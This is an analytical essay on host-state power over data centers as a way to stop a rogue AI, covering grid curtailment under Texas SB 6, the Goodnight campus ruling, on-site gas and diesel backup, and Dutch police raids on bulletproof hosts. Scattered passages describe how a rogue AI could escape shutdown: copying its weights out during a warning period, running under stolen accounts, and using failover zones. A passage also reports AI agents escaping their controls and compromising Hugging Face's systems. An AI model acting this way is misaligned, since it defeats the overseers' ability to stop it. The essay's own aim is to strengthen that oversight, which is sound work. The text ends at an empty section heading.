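# Host-state power over data centers as a check on AI systems

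## What a government controls when computers sit on its land

An AI system is software that runs on specialised chips in data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of servers and the cooling plant, power equipment and network links they need. The country where a data center stands is its host state. The host state's police can enter the building, its courts can give orders to the owner, and its laws bind the company that runs the electricity grid. This is why people often respond to worries about AI systems escaping human control by saying that somebody can always pull the plug.

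That reply assumes that every running copy of an AI system, however many there are, is on a machine that some state can reach. This matters most for a rogue AI, a system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Such a system might ignore an instruction to stop, but it cannot keep running on machines that have lost power.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off single servers, but a very powerful system runs across many, so no single switch stops it. The article also quotes President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them". After its agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI is working towards shutdown procedures that need no human. If a company's own shutdown measures fail or the company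 will not use them, the government still has its control over the buildings.

### What a data center needs

A data center needs outside resources to keep running for long. Different authorities control these resources, and how quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on the resource.

| What the site needs | Who can withhold it | How soon the machines stop |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Planning office, courts, police | Slowly through the courts; at once if police occupy the site |
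| Electricity | Grid operator, energy regulator, energy ministry | Within seconds, unless batteries and generators take over |
| Cooling | Water utility, environmental regulator | Minutes to hours after the plant stops |
| Network cables | Telecoms authority, or a court order to the carriers | They keep running, but nobody outside can use them |
| Staff | Police, labor and immigration authorities | Days to weeks, as faults pile up |
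| Spare parts and new chips | Customs, and export offices in the supplier's country | Months |

The obvious way for a government to control a data center is through its electricity supply. A grid operator can order a curtailment, which requires a user to reduce or stop drawing power, and Texas law provides for such orders to its largest users. But data centers have diesel generators and, increasingly, their own onsite power plants, so they can keep running after a grid cut until their fuel runs out or police intervene.

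A host government's control over network connections deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the government cuts a data center's network cables, an AI system running inside would keep computing, but it could no longer act on the outside world or copy itself elsewhere. With a rogue AI, preventing those actions may be more urgent than stopping the computation.

Authorities also have power before a site opens, when the operator needs permission and a grid connection. Ireland's energy regulator requires new data centers to provide their own generating capacity as a condition of connecting. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Québec, puts blockchain computing in a separate rate category, and a customer who declared another use can face different costs if the utility finds cryptocurrency mining there within five years. Neither rule was designed for AI safety, but Hydro-Québec's shows that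 a utility can treat identical buildings differently based on what their computers are used for.

Another country may control the supply of spare parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). If the chips in a data hall failed, few host states could make replacements in their own factories.

### Territory, company and staff

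The host state's power rests on the territorial principle, under which a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct within its borders or with substantial effects there. International law also recognises a nationality principle, under which a state may assert jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even for what they do abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). The home state, where a data center's owner or operator has its headquarters, therefore also has a claim on the building. It exercises that claim through an extraterritorial order, a legal demand that its own company do something with machines or data in another country.

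Governments can also act against the people who run a site. Technicians who replace failed parts live near the building and are subject to the host state's laws. The engineers who run the control plane, the software a cloud provider uses to start, stop and manage its customers' machines, may work on another continent. Suppose a company headquartered in Seattle owns a campus in Malaysia and manages it from Dublin. Malaysian police can enter the campus and cut the power. An American court can order the company to shut the campus without sending anyone to Malaysia. Irish authorities have no authority over the building and little over the parent company, but they can detain the engineers whose credentials control every machine there.

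*Beyond Training* (2026) adopts Hawkins and colleagues' three levels of sovereignty over computing: the territory where the machines stand, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the company that sold the chips. A government may have the machines on its territory while foreign companies run them and supply the chips. In the sample that Richardson and colleagues collected, American companies run about half of the data centers outside the United States, measured by investment.

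Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim does not amount to control. Several governments can claim authority over the same building, and whether any of them can compel its operator to hand over data or restrict computing depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Only the host state can act without the company's cooperation, by sending officers to seize the building. But to stop one model while leaving a hospital's records running on the next rack, a government needs the operator's staff and software, which the company's home state may be better placed to obtain.

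### Where AI computing stands

AI computing is concentrated in far fewer than a hundred countries, so control over it depends on relatively few governments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and public records, listed 99 large AI data centers in late November 2026. They had 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The five largest data centers by power are all in the United States and account for more than a quarter of the listed power capacity for computing equipment. The table gives their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

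| Site | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Texas alone has 15 of the 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The biggest American campuses are still growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These estimates are made without access to the sites, and about 80% of the time a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true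 value.

Customs and production records used in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and 18% in all other countries. Epoch AI's earlier count of known chip clusters, from May 2025, put the American share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The United States has a smaller share of computing of every kind, 54% according to an industry estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues.

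Ownership is even more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the host state is also the owner's home state for most of the world's AI chips.

Most other governments have little AI computing on their land to control. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises how some researchers sort countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI systems, a "Compute South" that can mainly run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no significant AI computing. A government in the Compute Desert can ban an AI service at its borders, but it has no machines to switch off.

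### Four conditions

Owning the ground under the machines gives a state a hold over an AI system only if all of the following are true:

1. The state knows where the system runs.
2. The state has the legal power to act there.
3. The state can act before the system moves.
4. The state will bear the cost of acting.

Buildings are much easier to learn about than software. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers with no official powers find large sites through company announcements, news reports, satellite images and permits. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its survey covered only 44% of global AI computing in September 2026, when it listed 86 sites, and sites under 100 megawatts are much harder to spot. Chips are also hard to track. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and their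 middle estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing capacity there.

Mostly, only a data center's operator can tell what runs inside it. European rules require operators of data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year, but not what their machines compute. Cloud providers do track location. They divide their facilities into regions, each a cluster of sites in one area, and divide the regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with separate power and cooling. Providers also let customers confine processing to a chosen region, which *Beyond Training* rates as a control that companies can already deploy. An honest customer's AI system can therefore be located, but a rogue AI using stolen accounts may run in several places under other people's names. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as a National Security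 Council facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response.

A host state has strong legal powers over a data center when the building is on fire or a crime is suspected. Those powers are harder to apply when a program misbehaves but its owner has broken no law, a case the legislators who drafted them did not have in mind. A police search usually requires a suspected offence, and an order to cut power usually requires a strained grid. A government may therefore have the power to close a site but need days to find the statute that allows it.

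Model weights can be moved quickly, but the hardware that runs them can't. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who holds the file can copy it and run it on suitable hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under fifteen minutes, faster than any court can act. But the file does nothing until it reaches chips that can run it, and a campus the size of Colossus 2 can't be sent over a network. A rogue AI that loses its home site keeps its weights if it copied them in time, but it loses most of its running copies until it finds machines elsewhere, perhaps on small clusters that nobody monitors.

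An unwanted program shut out of one data center may not have trouble finding other machines. Most AI computing capacity is not in use by the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI, so much of it lies outside the firms a government would call first. Cloud providers also build their services so that another zone takes over when one fails. This protects customers from floods and fires, but it would also help the program survive a raid on a single building.

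Legal analysis tends to leave out the harm a shutdown does to bystanders, whose services may run in the same buildings or regions as the targeted system. According to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest AI data centers*, Northern Virginia holds nearly 12% of the world's hyperscale capacity, meaning capacity in very large data centers run by or for the major cloud and AI companies. A government that cut off Northern Virginia would harm a great many people who had nothing to do with the AI system it was targeting.

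In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) arrive at a similar list from an engineering perspective. They write the capacity to intervene as a function of six things: how well people can locate the process, how visible its behavior is, whether someone has effective authority, whether its parts can be isolated, how far important functions depend on it, and what independent fallback exists. They don't specify the function's form or give measured values, so it can serve as a checklist but can't produce a score. The list is still useful for checking the four conditions because it separates seeing that something is wrong from knowing where it is happening. A state can know where every data center in the country is and still fail to see that something is wrong.

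### The case for relying on this hold, and the case against

The best argument for relying on host-state power is that a large population of AI systems needs buildings that are hard to hide. A post on the blog Cold Takes argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Those copies need chips, the chips need hundreds of megawatts, and a site that draws that much power shows up on satellite images and in a utility's records. The more copies there are, the fewer buildings can house them and the harder those buildings are to hide. Cutting the power also doesn't require anyone to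 understand the system's goals or persuade it of anything, so it works as well on a deceptive program as on an honest one.

Critics can accept all of this about electricity and still doubt that anyone would cut the power in time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a plan to switch a system off depends on people noticing the danger early enough, tracing it to machines within reach, and interrupting those machines without causing something worse. They accept that these conditions can be met, especially where a system has clear boundaries and its operators have rehearsed stopping it. They worry about the gradual case, in which several systems in several jurisdictions each contribute a little to the danger and essential services have come to depend on them. An organization can then have the legal authority and physical access to stop a machine but no workable way to do without it. Stopping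 a system also does not undo what people and other software have already done with its output.

The disagreement is mainly about when the danger becomes visible. If a system's behavior reveals that it is misaligned while it still depends on a few American data center campuses, the US government alone has nearly every power it needs to stop it. If the same system behaves well for three years while banks and power companies build their operations around it, the government has the same powers but much less reason to use them.

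## How Texas can cut power to data centers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), or SB 6, sets out how a grid operator can disconnect a data center from the grid. The law took effect on June 20, 2025. It deals with the strain that very large new customers put on the power system, and its curtailment rules apply whatever a customer's computers are doing. But it provides a way to cut power to many AI sites now under construction and specifies who may do so.

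Three types of organizations share the work of cutting power to data centers in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit company, operates the grid that serves most of the state. The Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises ERCOT, writes the detailed rules and decides individual cases. Local utilities, some of them small rural cooperatives, run the lines to customers' sites.

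### What Senate Bill 6 requires

SB 6 requires the commission to set connection standards for large loads, which are sites that demand more than 75 megawatts, and lets it choose a lower threshold if needed. The standards apply only to customers who ask for a new or bigger connection, so a data center that joined the grid earlier and has not grown is exempt. Four provisions allow ERCOT to reduce the power a data center draws, and each covers different sites.

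| Provision | Sites it covers | When ERCOT can use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | Non-critical customers on transmission-voltage lines that connected after December 31, 2025 | Supply can't meet demand and ERCOT orders blackouts | The utility cuts the site's power |
| Backup order | New or expanded large loads whose backup generators can carry at least half of their demand | ERCOT has used up nearly all the reserves it can buy | The site starts its generators or reduces its load |
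| Co-location conditions | New large loads that share a grid connection with an existing power plant | An actual or expected grid emergency | The site stops drawing power so that the plant can supply the grid |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of 75 megawatts or more | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The site reduces its load for a fee |

Firm load shed, a grid operator's last resort, cuts off customers who have paid for uninterrupted power. SB 6 requires each utility to have a protocol for cutting off its new transmission-voltage customers during firm load shed, and to install any necessary equipment before they connect. Butler Snow, a law firm, reads the provision as covering every non-critical customer of this kind. The 75-megawatt threshold does not apply, so a 40-megawatt AI site on a transmission line needs the equipment too.

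ERCOT gives the instruction and the local utility carries it out. The utility is supposed to confer with the customer, where possible, to reduce the load in an orderly way. It can also open the circuit breaker on the line, which takes a fraction of a second and needs no help from anyone inside the data center.

Under the backup order, by contrast, the customer chooses how to comply. A data center that starts its diesel generators and keeps every server running has complied with the law, because ERCOT's goal is only to free up power on the grid.

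The commission split the rulemaking into five projects, which Perkins Coie's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* lists with their planned dates. The rule on sharing a connection with a power plant is the furthest along. The Texas Register (2026) published the adopted version on April 10, and the commission has since applied it. The general connection standards, which include the backup order, were due by mid-2026, the paid program later that year, and rules on sharing the cost of transmission lines by the end of the year. In June 2026 the commission also approved a process for studying connection requests in batches, but Governor Greg Abbott's audit of data centers then delayed the first batch. San Saba News' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* reported at the time that the commission was still writing rules to keep connection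 costs off household bills.

ERCOT's authority is also in dispute. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* covered a separate set of standards on ride-through, a site's ability to stay connected through a brief grid disturbance. Data centers and other industrial users argued that ERCOT has no power to regulate retail customers of any size, and the article reported that a lawsuit was possible. If a court agreed with them, ERCOT would keep the powers SB 6 expressly gives it but would have little room to add to them.

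### The Goodnight case

The commission first applied its co-location rule to the Goodnight campus, near the town of Claude in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centers, developed the campus for Google. The campus is next to Goodnight Wind, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm that opened in 2024. Crusoe planned two blocks of computing, Load One at 265 megawatts and Load Two at 260 megawatts, and wanted to net meter both.

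Under net metering, the data center and the wind farm share one connection to the grid, and ERCOT bills the difference between the power used and the power produced. If the wind farm produces 200 megawatts while the two loads use 525, the site counts as drawing 325. SB 6 requires approval because the grid loses a power plant it relied on. ERCOT gets 120 days to study a proposal, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved.

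The commissioners approved Load One 5–0 on April 23, 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). They decided Load Two's case, Docket 59220, on July 24. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes the dispute. The commission had already required Load One to give up 265.5 megawatts within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. ERCOT wanted Load Two to shut down completely as well, for a combined reduction of 525.5 megawatts behind a wind farm that can produce at most 265.5.

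Crusoe, the wind farm and Ensign Infrastructure, which had taken over Load Two from Crusoe in March, called this double counting. They argued that the law lets the commission make up only for the power plant that the grid has lost, and that cutting Load One already did that. ERCOT replied that developers could exploit such a limit by pairing a large data center with a small generator. A 1,000-megawatt site with a 50-megawatt generator, for example, would have to give up only 50 megawatts in an emergency. At the time, ERCOT had pending requests from large loads totaling more than 233 gigawatts.

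The commission sided with ERCOT, on the ground that both loads sit behind the same connection. Suppose the wind farm is running at full power:

- With both loads on, the site draws 525 − 265.5 = 259.5 megawatts from the grid.
- With only Load One off, Load Two uses 260 megawatts of the wind farm's output and 5.5 reach the grid.
- With both off, all 265.5 megawatts reach the grid.

The commission wanted the third result. The developers had a fair point, since a 260-megawatt factory elsewhere in Texas would draw just as much power from the grid during an emergency, and nobody would order it to close on half an hour's notice. And in calm weather the wind farm generates nothing, yet both loads must still disconnect. But ERCOT's worry about token generators is hard to address under a rule that ties the cut to the generator's size. The commission's choice matters a good deal for control over AI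 systems because the grid operator can now disconnect a site's whole load, however small the power plant beside it.

The order requires Load Two to disconnect fully within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, according to Construction Dive. ERCOT should give an hour's warning "when practicable", and the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The data center receives no payment for the interruption and can't sell its flexibility through ERCOT's paid programs. The conditions bind any later owner, so Crusoe could not have avoided them by transferring the load to Ensign. Between three and five years after the order, the wind farm and Ensign must ask the commission to decide whether to keep, change or drop the conditions.

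### What a sudden stop does to the machines

Crusoe argued that an AI data center can't safely shut down in 30 minutes and wanted at least an hour. According to Latitude Media, Crusoe warned of "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and of computing work lost for good. The commission answered that the grid's needs "override any individualized concerns" about the hardware. In its view, a developer who shares a power plant's connection gets onto the grid sooner and accepts a known risk in return. The commission's answer didn't settle whether Crusoe was right about the damage, and Crusoe had a commercial reason to describe it in strong terms.

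How much work an AI system loses in a power cut depends on what it is doing. A training run uses thousands of chips in step with one another, so losing some of them stops them all. To limit the loss, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the running totals that the training method needs. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter is 12 terabytes, which a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second saves in two minutes. Thirty minutes' warning is therefore more than enough time to save one, and a run that gets no warning loses only the work since its last checkpoint. If 100,000 chips save once an hour and each chip-hour costs two dollars, a sudden cut wastes at most about $200,000 of computing. A system that is answering users' questions loses little beyond the conversations in progress.

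Physical damage is harder to estimate. Chips running at full power overheat quickly if their cooling pumps stop, though protective circuits normally shut them off first. Cutting power to the chips and pumps together is less dangerous than cutting it to the pumps alone. Some worn parts also fail when they cool and heat up again, so a campus with tens of thousands of servers would probably have many failures at once when it restarted. Repairs would be expensive, but there is no reason to think from this that most of the machines would be lost.

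When the target is a rogue AI, the warning period is a bigger problem than the damage. In the 30 minutes that let an operator save its work, a program with a ten-gigabit connection could send out two copies of a one-terabyte file of weights. A government would need to cut the network cables first or have the utility open the breaker without notice. Cutting the power also leaves the weights on the site's disks, so the same system could run again once the power returns, unless somebody has wiped the storage.

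### Could the gas turbines keep Goodnight running?

A grid order has no effect on power that never crosses the grid, and Crusoe has planned a great deal of such power. In January 2026 it applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, for permission to build 933 megawatts of gas generation at Goodnight. The evidence suggests that construction of the turbines has not begun, although some accounts of the campus, including White & Case's, treat it as under way. *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects, reports no turbines in a satellite image from February 24, when two of the buildings were finished and four more were going up. TCEQ's notice, *Resumen en Lenguaje Sencillo del Permiso Inicial de Revisión de Nuevas Fuentes*, lists the air permit as pending. As late as September 28, *Google's Goodnight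 Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) still called the gas plant "proposed", with its permits and water supply unsettled.

If Crusoe does build the plant, the computers it can keep running when grid power is cut will depend on the wiring. In the design Cleanview describes, buildings one to four are on the grid, with 173 diesel generators as backup that can produce 519 megawatts. Buildings five and six have no grid connection and run on gas alone. The gas plant also backs up building four. The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) describes a county tax agreement that lists up to 530 megawatts for the first four buildings. That almost matches the 525 megawatts of Load One and Load Two, so the two loads are very probably those four buildings.

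Google's campus appears to be on ERCOT's grid. The commission's docket treats the wind farm and both loads as part of ERCOT's system, and Baxtel's *Crusoe*, a directory entry, lists an ERCOT connection through Greenbelt Electric Cooperative. Cleanview instead places the campus on the grid of the Southwest Power Pool, which serves much of the Great Plains, and an ERCOT order would have no effect there. If the campus is on ERCOT's grid, the staff of Greenbelt, a rural cooperative, would be the ones to cut off its power.

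New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that earlier county filings put the whole campus at 1,030 megawatts. Subtracting the two grid loads leaves 505 megawatts for the island. If the four grid buildings are the same size, building four uses about 131 megawatts. The table shows what would still be running after an order to disconnect both loads, once the site's short-term batteries were empty.

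| Power available after the grid order | Computing load that can stay on |
|---|---|
| No turbines, no diesel | None |
| No turbines, all diesel generators running | 519 of 525 MW, while the fuel lasts |
| Turbines wired as planned, no diesel | About 636 of 1,030 MW |
| Turbines wired to every building, no diesel | 933 of 1,030 MW |
| Turbines wired as planned, plus diesel | All 1,030 MW |

These are upper limits, because they assume every machine runs at its rated output and none is under repair. The island may also need more than 505 megawatts. Crusoe's permit application describes turbines that run at full load all the time. That would leave less gas power for building four, but the total that stays on would be closer to 933 megawatts.

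On these figures, the grid order would not stop the data center for long if the operator has fuel and wants to continue. Latitude Media reports that a site may comply with the rule by switching to backup power. Demand on ERCOT's grid would then fall by 525 megawatts while the servers kept running. Without any backup, the same order would shut down the whole present campus, or three of the six buildings once the turbines are built.

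The curtailment rule also gives developers a reason to buy more backup. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that sharing a power plant's connection now practically requires enough backup to carry the whole load off the grid for a meaningful time, though he called this an "untested assumption". White & Case likewise expects the 30-minute shutdowns to make long-lasting batteries and fully separate power systems more attractive. Texas may end up with an effective way to cut grid power to data centers that can run almost normally without it.

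### Batteries, diesel and gas

A host state also has power over the supplies that backup systems need. Most data halls have batteries that last a few minutes, long enough for the generators to start. Cleanview estimates that Goodnight may also get about a gigawatt of larger batteries. If those could run at full output for two hours, they could power the two grid loads for a little under four hours. After that, someone would have to supply electricity to recharge them.

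Diesel lasts longer but has to come by road. Large generators burn roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so supplying 519 megawatts would take about 140,000 liters an hour, or around a hundred tanker trucks a day. Data centers commonly keep a day or two of fuel on site, so a government could stop the trucks with a few police cars and wait for the fuel to run out. Air permits also commonly limit how many hours emergency generators may run in a year, and SB 6 expressly does not authorize exceeding emissions limits.

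Gas turbines are harder to wait out but easier to stop. A 933-megawatt plant that turns about 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns some 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. Hardly any data center could store that much, so the turbines depend on a constant supply from a pipeline. Trinetti reports that the Goodnight plant has firm pipeline capacity under contract from December 2026. The pipeline company could stop all 20 turbines by closing one valve, which would cut power to the island that ERCOT can't reach. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, oversees pipelines within the state.

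That makes the fuel supply a second point of control. SB 6 gives ERCOT powers over electricity but not gas, so an order to shut off one data center's gas would have to come from another agency under another law. SB 6 also protects some gas supplies, because facilities that the state has designated as critical for natural gas are exempt from the cut-off equipment. This exemption makes sense in a winter blackout, when power stations need gas to restore electricity.

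The site can also restart without power from the grid. Cleanview lists ten diesel generators at Goodnight that are used only to start the turbines from cold. A government that cut off the gas would have to keep control of the valve to prevent a restart.

### How much AI capacity will have its own power

Goodnight is a modest example. By November 2026, data centers in Texas held permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas generation, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. That is more than the 20.4 gigawatts that all 99 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide survey of large AI data centers could draw. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because permitted generators may not be built and developers install more of them than they need at any moment.

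| Project | Gas generation permitted | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Pecos County, developed by Pacifico Energy | 7,650 MW | The developer claims the largest such permit in the country |
| Stargate Frontier, for OpenAI | 2,582 MW | 620 engines; an earlier permit allowed 210 |
| Project Matador, near Amarillo | 90 large turbines | The developer has since asked to add 5,000 MW |

University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* describes the Pecos and Amarillo projects as part of an industry's departure from the power grid. That description fits the largest campuses, some of which may never need ERCOT's permission to draw power. Thermal images in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* show a gas turbine, one of ten there, running at OpenAI's Abilene campus in late March. The article also reports that Texas lets AI data centers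 start up such generators without public notice, so even people looking for them may learn of them late.

Permits give the state some control before a plant is built. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) explained that the governor's pause on environmental permits in the autumn of 2026 also applied to sites that planned to operate without the grid. But this control weakens once the state has issued a permit. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, told Fox News that she has no power to stop data centers that already have permits, and Cleanview expected the state to approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts before she took office.

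### Other grids

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, has also been rewriting its rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Latitude Media describes PJM's reforms, which federal regulators ordered, as more flexible than the Texas approach, with its state approvals and mandatory power cuts. The difference matters for AI because PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers. Perkins Coie expects other states to copy the Texas framework. If they do, the Goodnight conditions could become a common model.

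Ireland has taken nearly the opposite approach, requiring new data centers to bring their own generating capacity. This works well against power shortages, but a data center that can power itself will also keep running if it is disconnected from the grid. Texas leaves the decision to the developer, though its 30-minute rule discourages going without backup.

### What the power is for

ERCOT can use its mandatory powers under SB 6 only when it is shedding firm load, has run through its reserves, or faces an emergency that threatens transmission or supply. If an AI system attacked hospitals from a Texas data center while the grid was running normally, ERCOT could not use these powers to stop it. If ERCOT declared a false emergency to do so, the data center's operator could easily win a lawsuit, and ERCOT would damage the trust that its real emergency orders depend on.

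The easiest way around this legal gap is for the company to agree to the shutoff. A customer can ask its utility to cut its power at any time, so the cooperative could disconnect the Goodnight data center at Google's request without a statute. The gap matters when the company refuses, or when its managers are still arguing about whether the system is out of control.

In that case Texas would need a different authority. A court could order the operator to shut down, but the state would first have to identify a law the operator had broken. The governor can declare a disaster over man-made causes as well as natural ones and might claim that this covers a computer program, but that use of the power is untested. The legislature could also extend SB 6 without requiring new equipment, because utilities could use the same breakers they can open during a power shortage. The amendment would need to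 specify who may order a shutoff, on what evidence, and whether the order covers gas supply and fuel deliveries as well as grid power.

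## Dutch police raids on criminal hosting companies

Cutting power to a data center stops every machine there, but police can stop a single tenant by entering the building and taking its servers. Dutch investigators have done this at least four times since February 2025, each time because they suspected a company of bulletproof hosting, which means renting out servers with a promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Customers of such companies use the servers for disinformation sites, attacks on government websites and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The raids show how a state can remove unwanted software from rented machines when the hosting company won't help, as it might have to do with a rogue AI.

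### From Zservers to WorkTitans

| Host and date | Legal ground | Length of the investigation | What investigators took | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers, February 2025 | Suspected help to cybercriminals | More than a year | 127 servers in Amsterdam | The host's Dutch servers |
| Unnamed, reportedly CrazyRDP, November 2025 | Suspected help to cybercriminals | Unpublished, but the host had come up in more than 80 cases since 2022 | About 250 servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer | Thousands of virtual servers |
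| WorkTitans and MIRhosting, May 2026 | Suspected breach of EU sanctions, under the Sanctions Act 1977 | Probably a year at most | More than 800 servers in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk | Part of the network |

Zservers was a Russian company with servers in Amsterdam. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it for allegedly supporting the ransomware gang LockBit, and Dutch police seized its servers the same week (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The sanctions had no legal force in the Netherlands, so the police needed their own criminal case. They found LockBit's hacking tools on the servers but did not arrest the two administrators the US Treasury named, both Russian nationals.

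The police said that only criminals used the second host. They did not name it, but press reports identified it as CrazyRDP. A host like this divides each physical server into many virtual ones and rents them out separately, so the removal of about 250 machines could cut off thousands of rented servers. Renting virtual servers also helps customers recover, because they can replace a lost one elsewhere within minutes.

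The third raid was the largest and relied on a different law. On May 18, 2026, the Dutch fiscal investigation service, FIOD, arrested the directors of two companies on suspicion of making economic resources available to entities under EU sanctions, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). The sanctions dated from May 20, 2025, so the alleged offence was less than a year old. FIOD searched three business premises and two data centers. It did not have to storm a fortified site, unlike the German police who raided CyberBunker, a host in a former military bunker, in 2019.

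KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that customers of WorkTitans' hosting brand, THE.Hosting, received a message that their server data was permanently lost. FIOD released both directors after questioning but still treats them as suspects, according to CNews' *Власти Нидерландов конфисковали 800 серверов у компании с предположительно российскими корнями* (2026).

Sanctions cases are easier to prosecute in one respect. To convict a host of helping with a cyberattack, prosecutors have to connect a particular attack to what the host knew about it. In a sanctions case, they have to show that the host supplied something of value to a listed person, whatever that person did with it. But a government must publish its sanctions list before enforcing it, which warns the targets, and here they found out even earlier.

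### How Stark Industries changed hands

The sanctioned company was Stark Industries Solutions. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, incorporated it in Britain on February 10, 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *One Step Ahead*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells research on cyber threats, describes Stark as a front for the brothers' Moldovan business, PQ.Hosting.

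Recorded Future followed the business through the public records of RIPE NCC, the organization in Amsterdam that registers internet addresses for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. A hosting company holds its addresses in blocks and has a network number, which it uses to tell neighboring networks which blocks' traffic to send it. Both are entries in the registry, and a company can transfer them without touching its machines.

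| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 13, 2025 | Stark transfers many of its Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company less than two months old |
| May 8 | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers are on the next sanctions list |
| May 13–16 | A new registry entry, PQ Hosting Plus, appears and takes over Stark's network number |
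| May 20 | The EU imposes sanctions on Stark and both brothers |
| May 29 | PQ.Hosting announces that it has ceased to exist and that THE.Hosting has its assets; address blocks start moving to WorkTitans |
| June 24 | WorkTitans has a network number of its own |

Andrey Nesterenko, MIRhosting's founder and one of the two men arrested, told KrebsOnSecurity that WorkTitans had received the hardware and customers before the sanctions appeared, and that nobody meant the transfer to evade them. The registry shows that WorkTitans received the address blocks only afterwards. Both accounts could be true, because hardware and address blocks can change owners separately.

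The suspects could lose the case even if the transfer happened early, because sanctions forbid both direct and indirect support. A company that took over the machines in April could still break the law in July if the brothers kept profiting from them. The prosecutors' case depends on who benefited after May 20, which is harder to determine from a registry than the date of the transfer.

The EU also left PQ.Hosting off its sanctions list, although Recorded Future points out that the EU mentioned the company several times in its reasons. The list omitted MIRhosting too, which was the Dutch firm that had supplied Stark's other main link to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) connected MIRhosting to WorkTitans, which presented itself as a recruitment firm, by showing that WorkTitans' founder had used a MIRhosting email address. The article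 appeared eight months before the raid, so investigators could have used it.

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", and the dates support that. WorkTitans first appeared in the registry eight days after the EU imposed them, and Dutch officers reached the servers almost a year later. Every EU government must agree to change the sanctions list, while the hosting business needed only a willing company and some registry forms.

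### Why the raid left much of the network working

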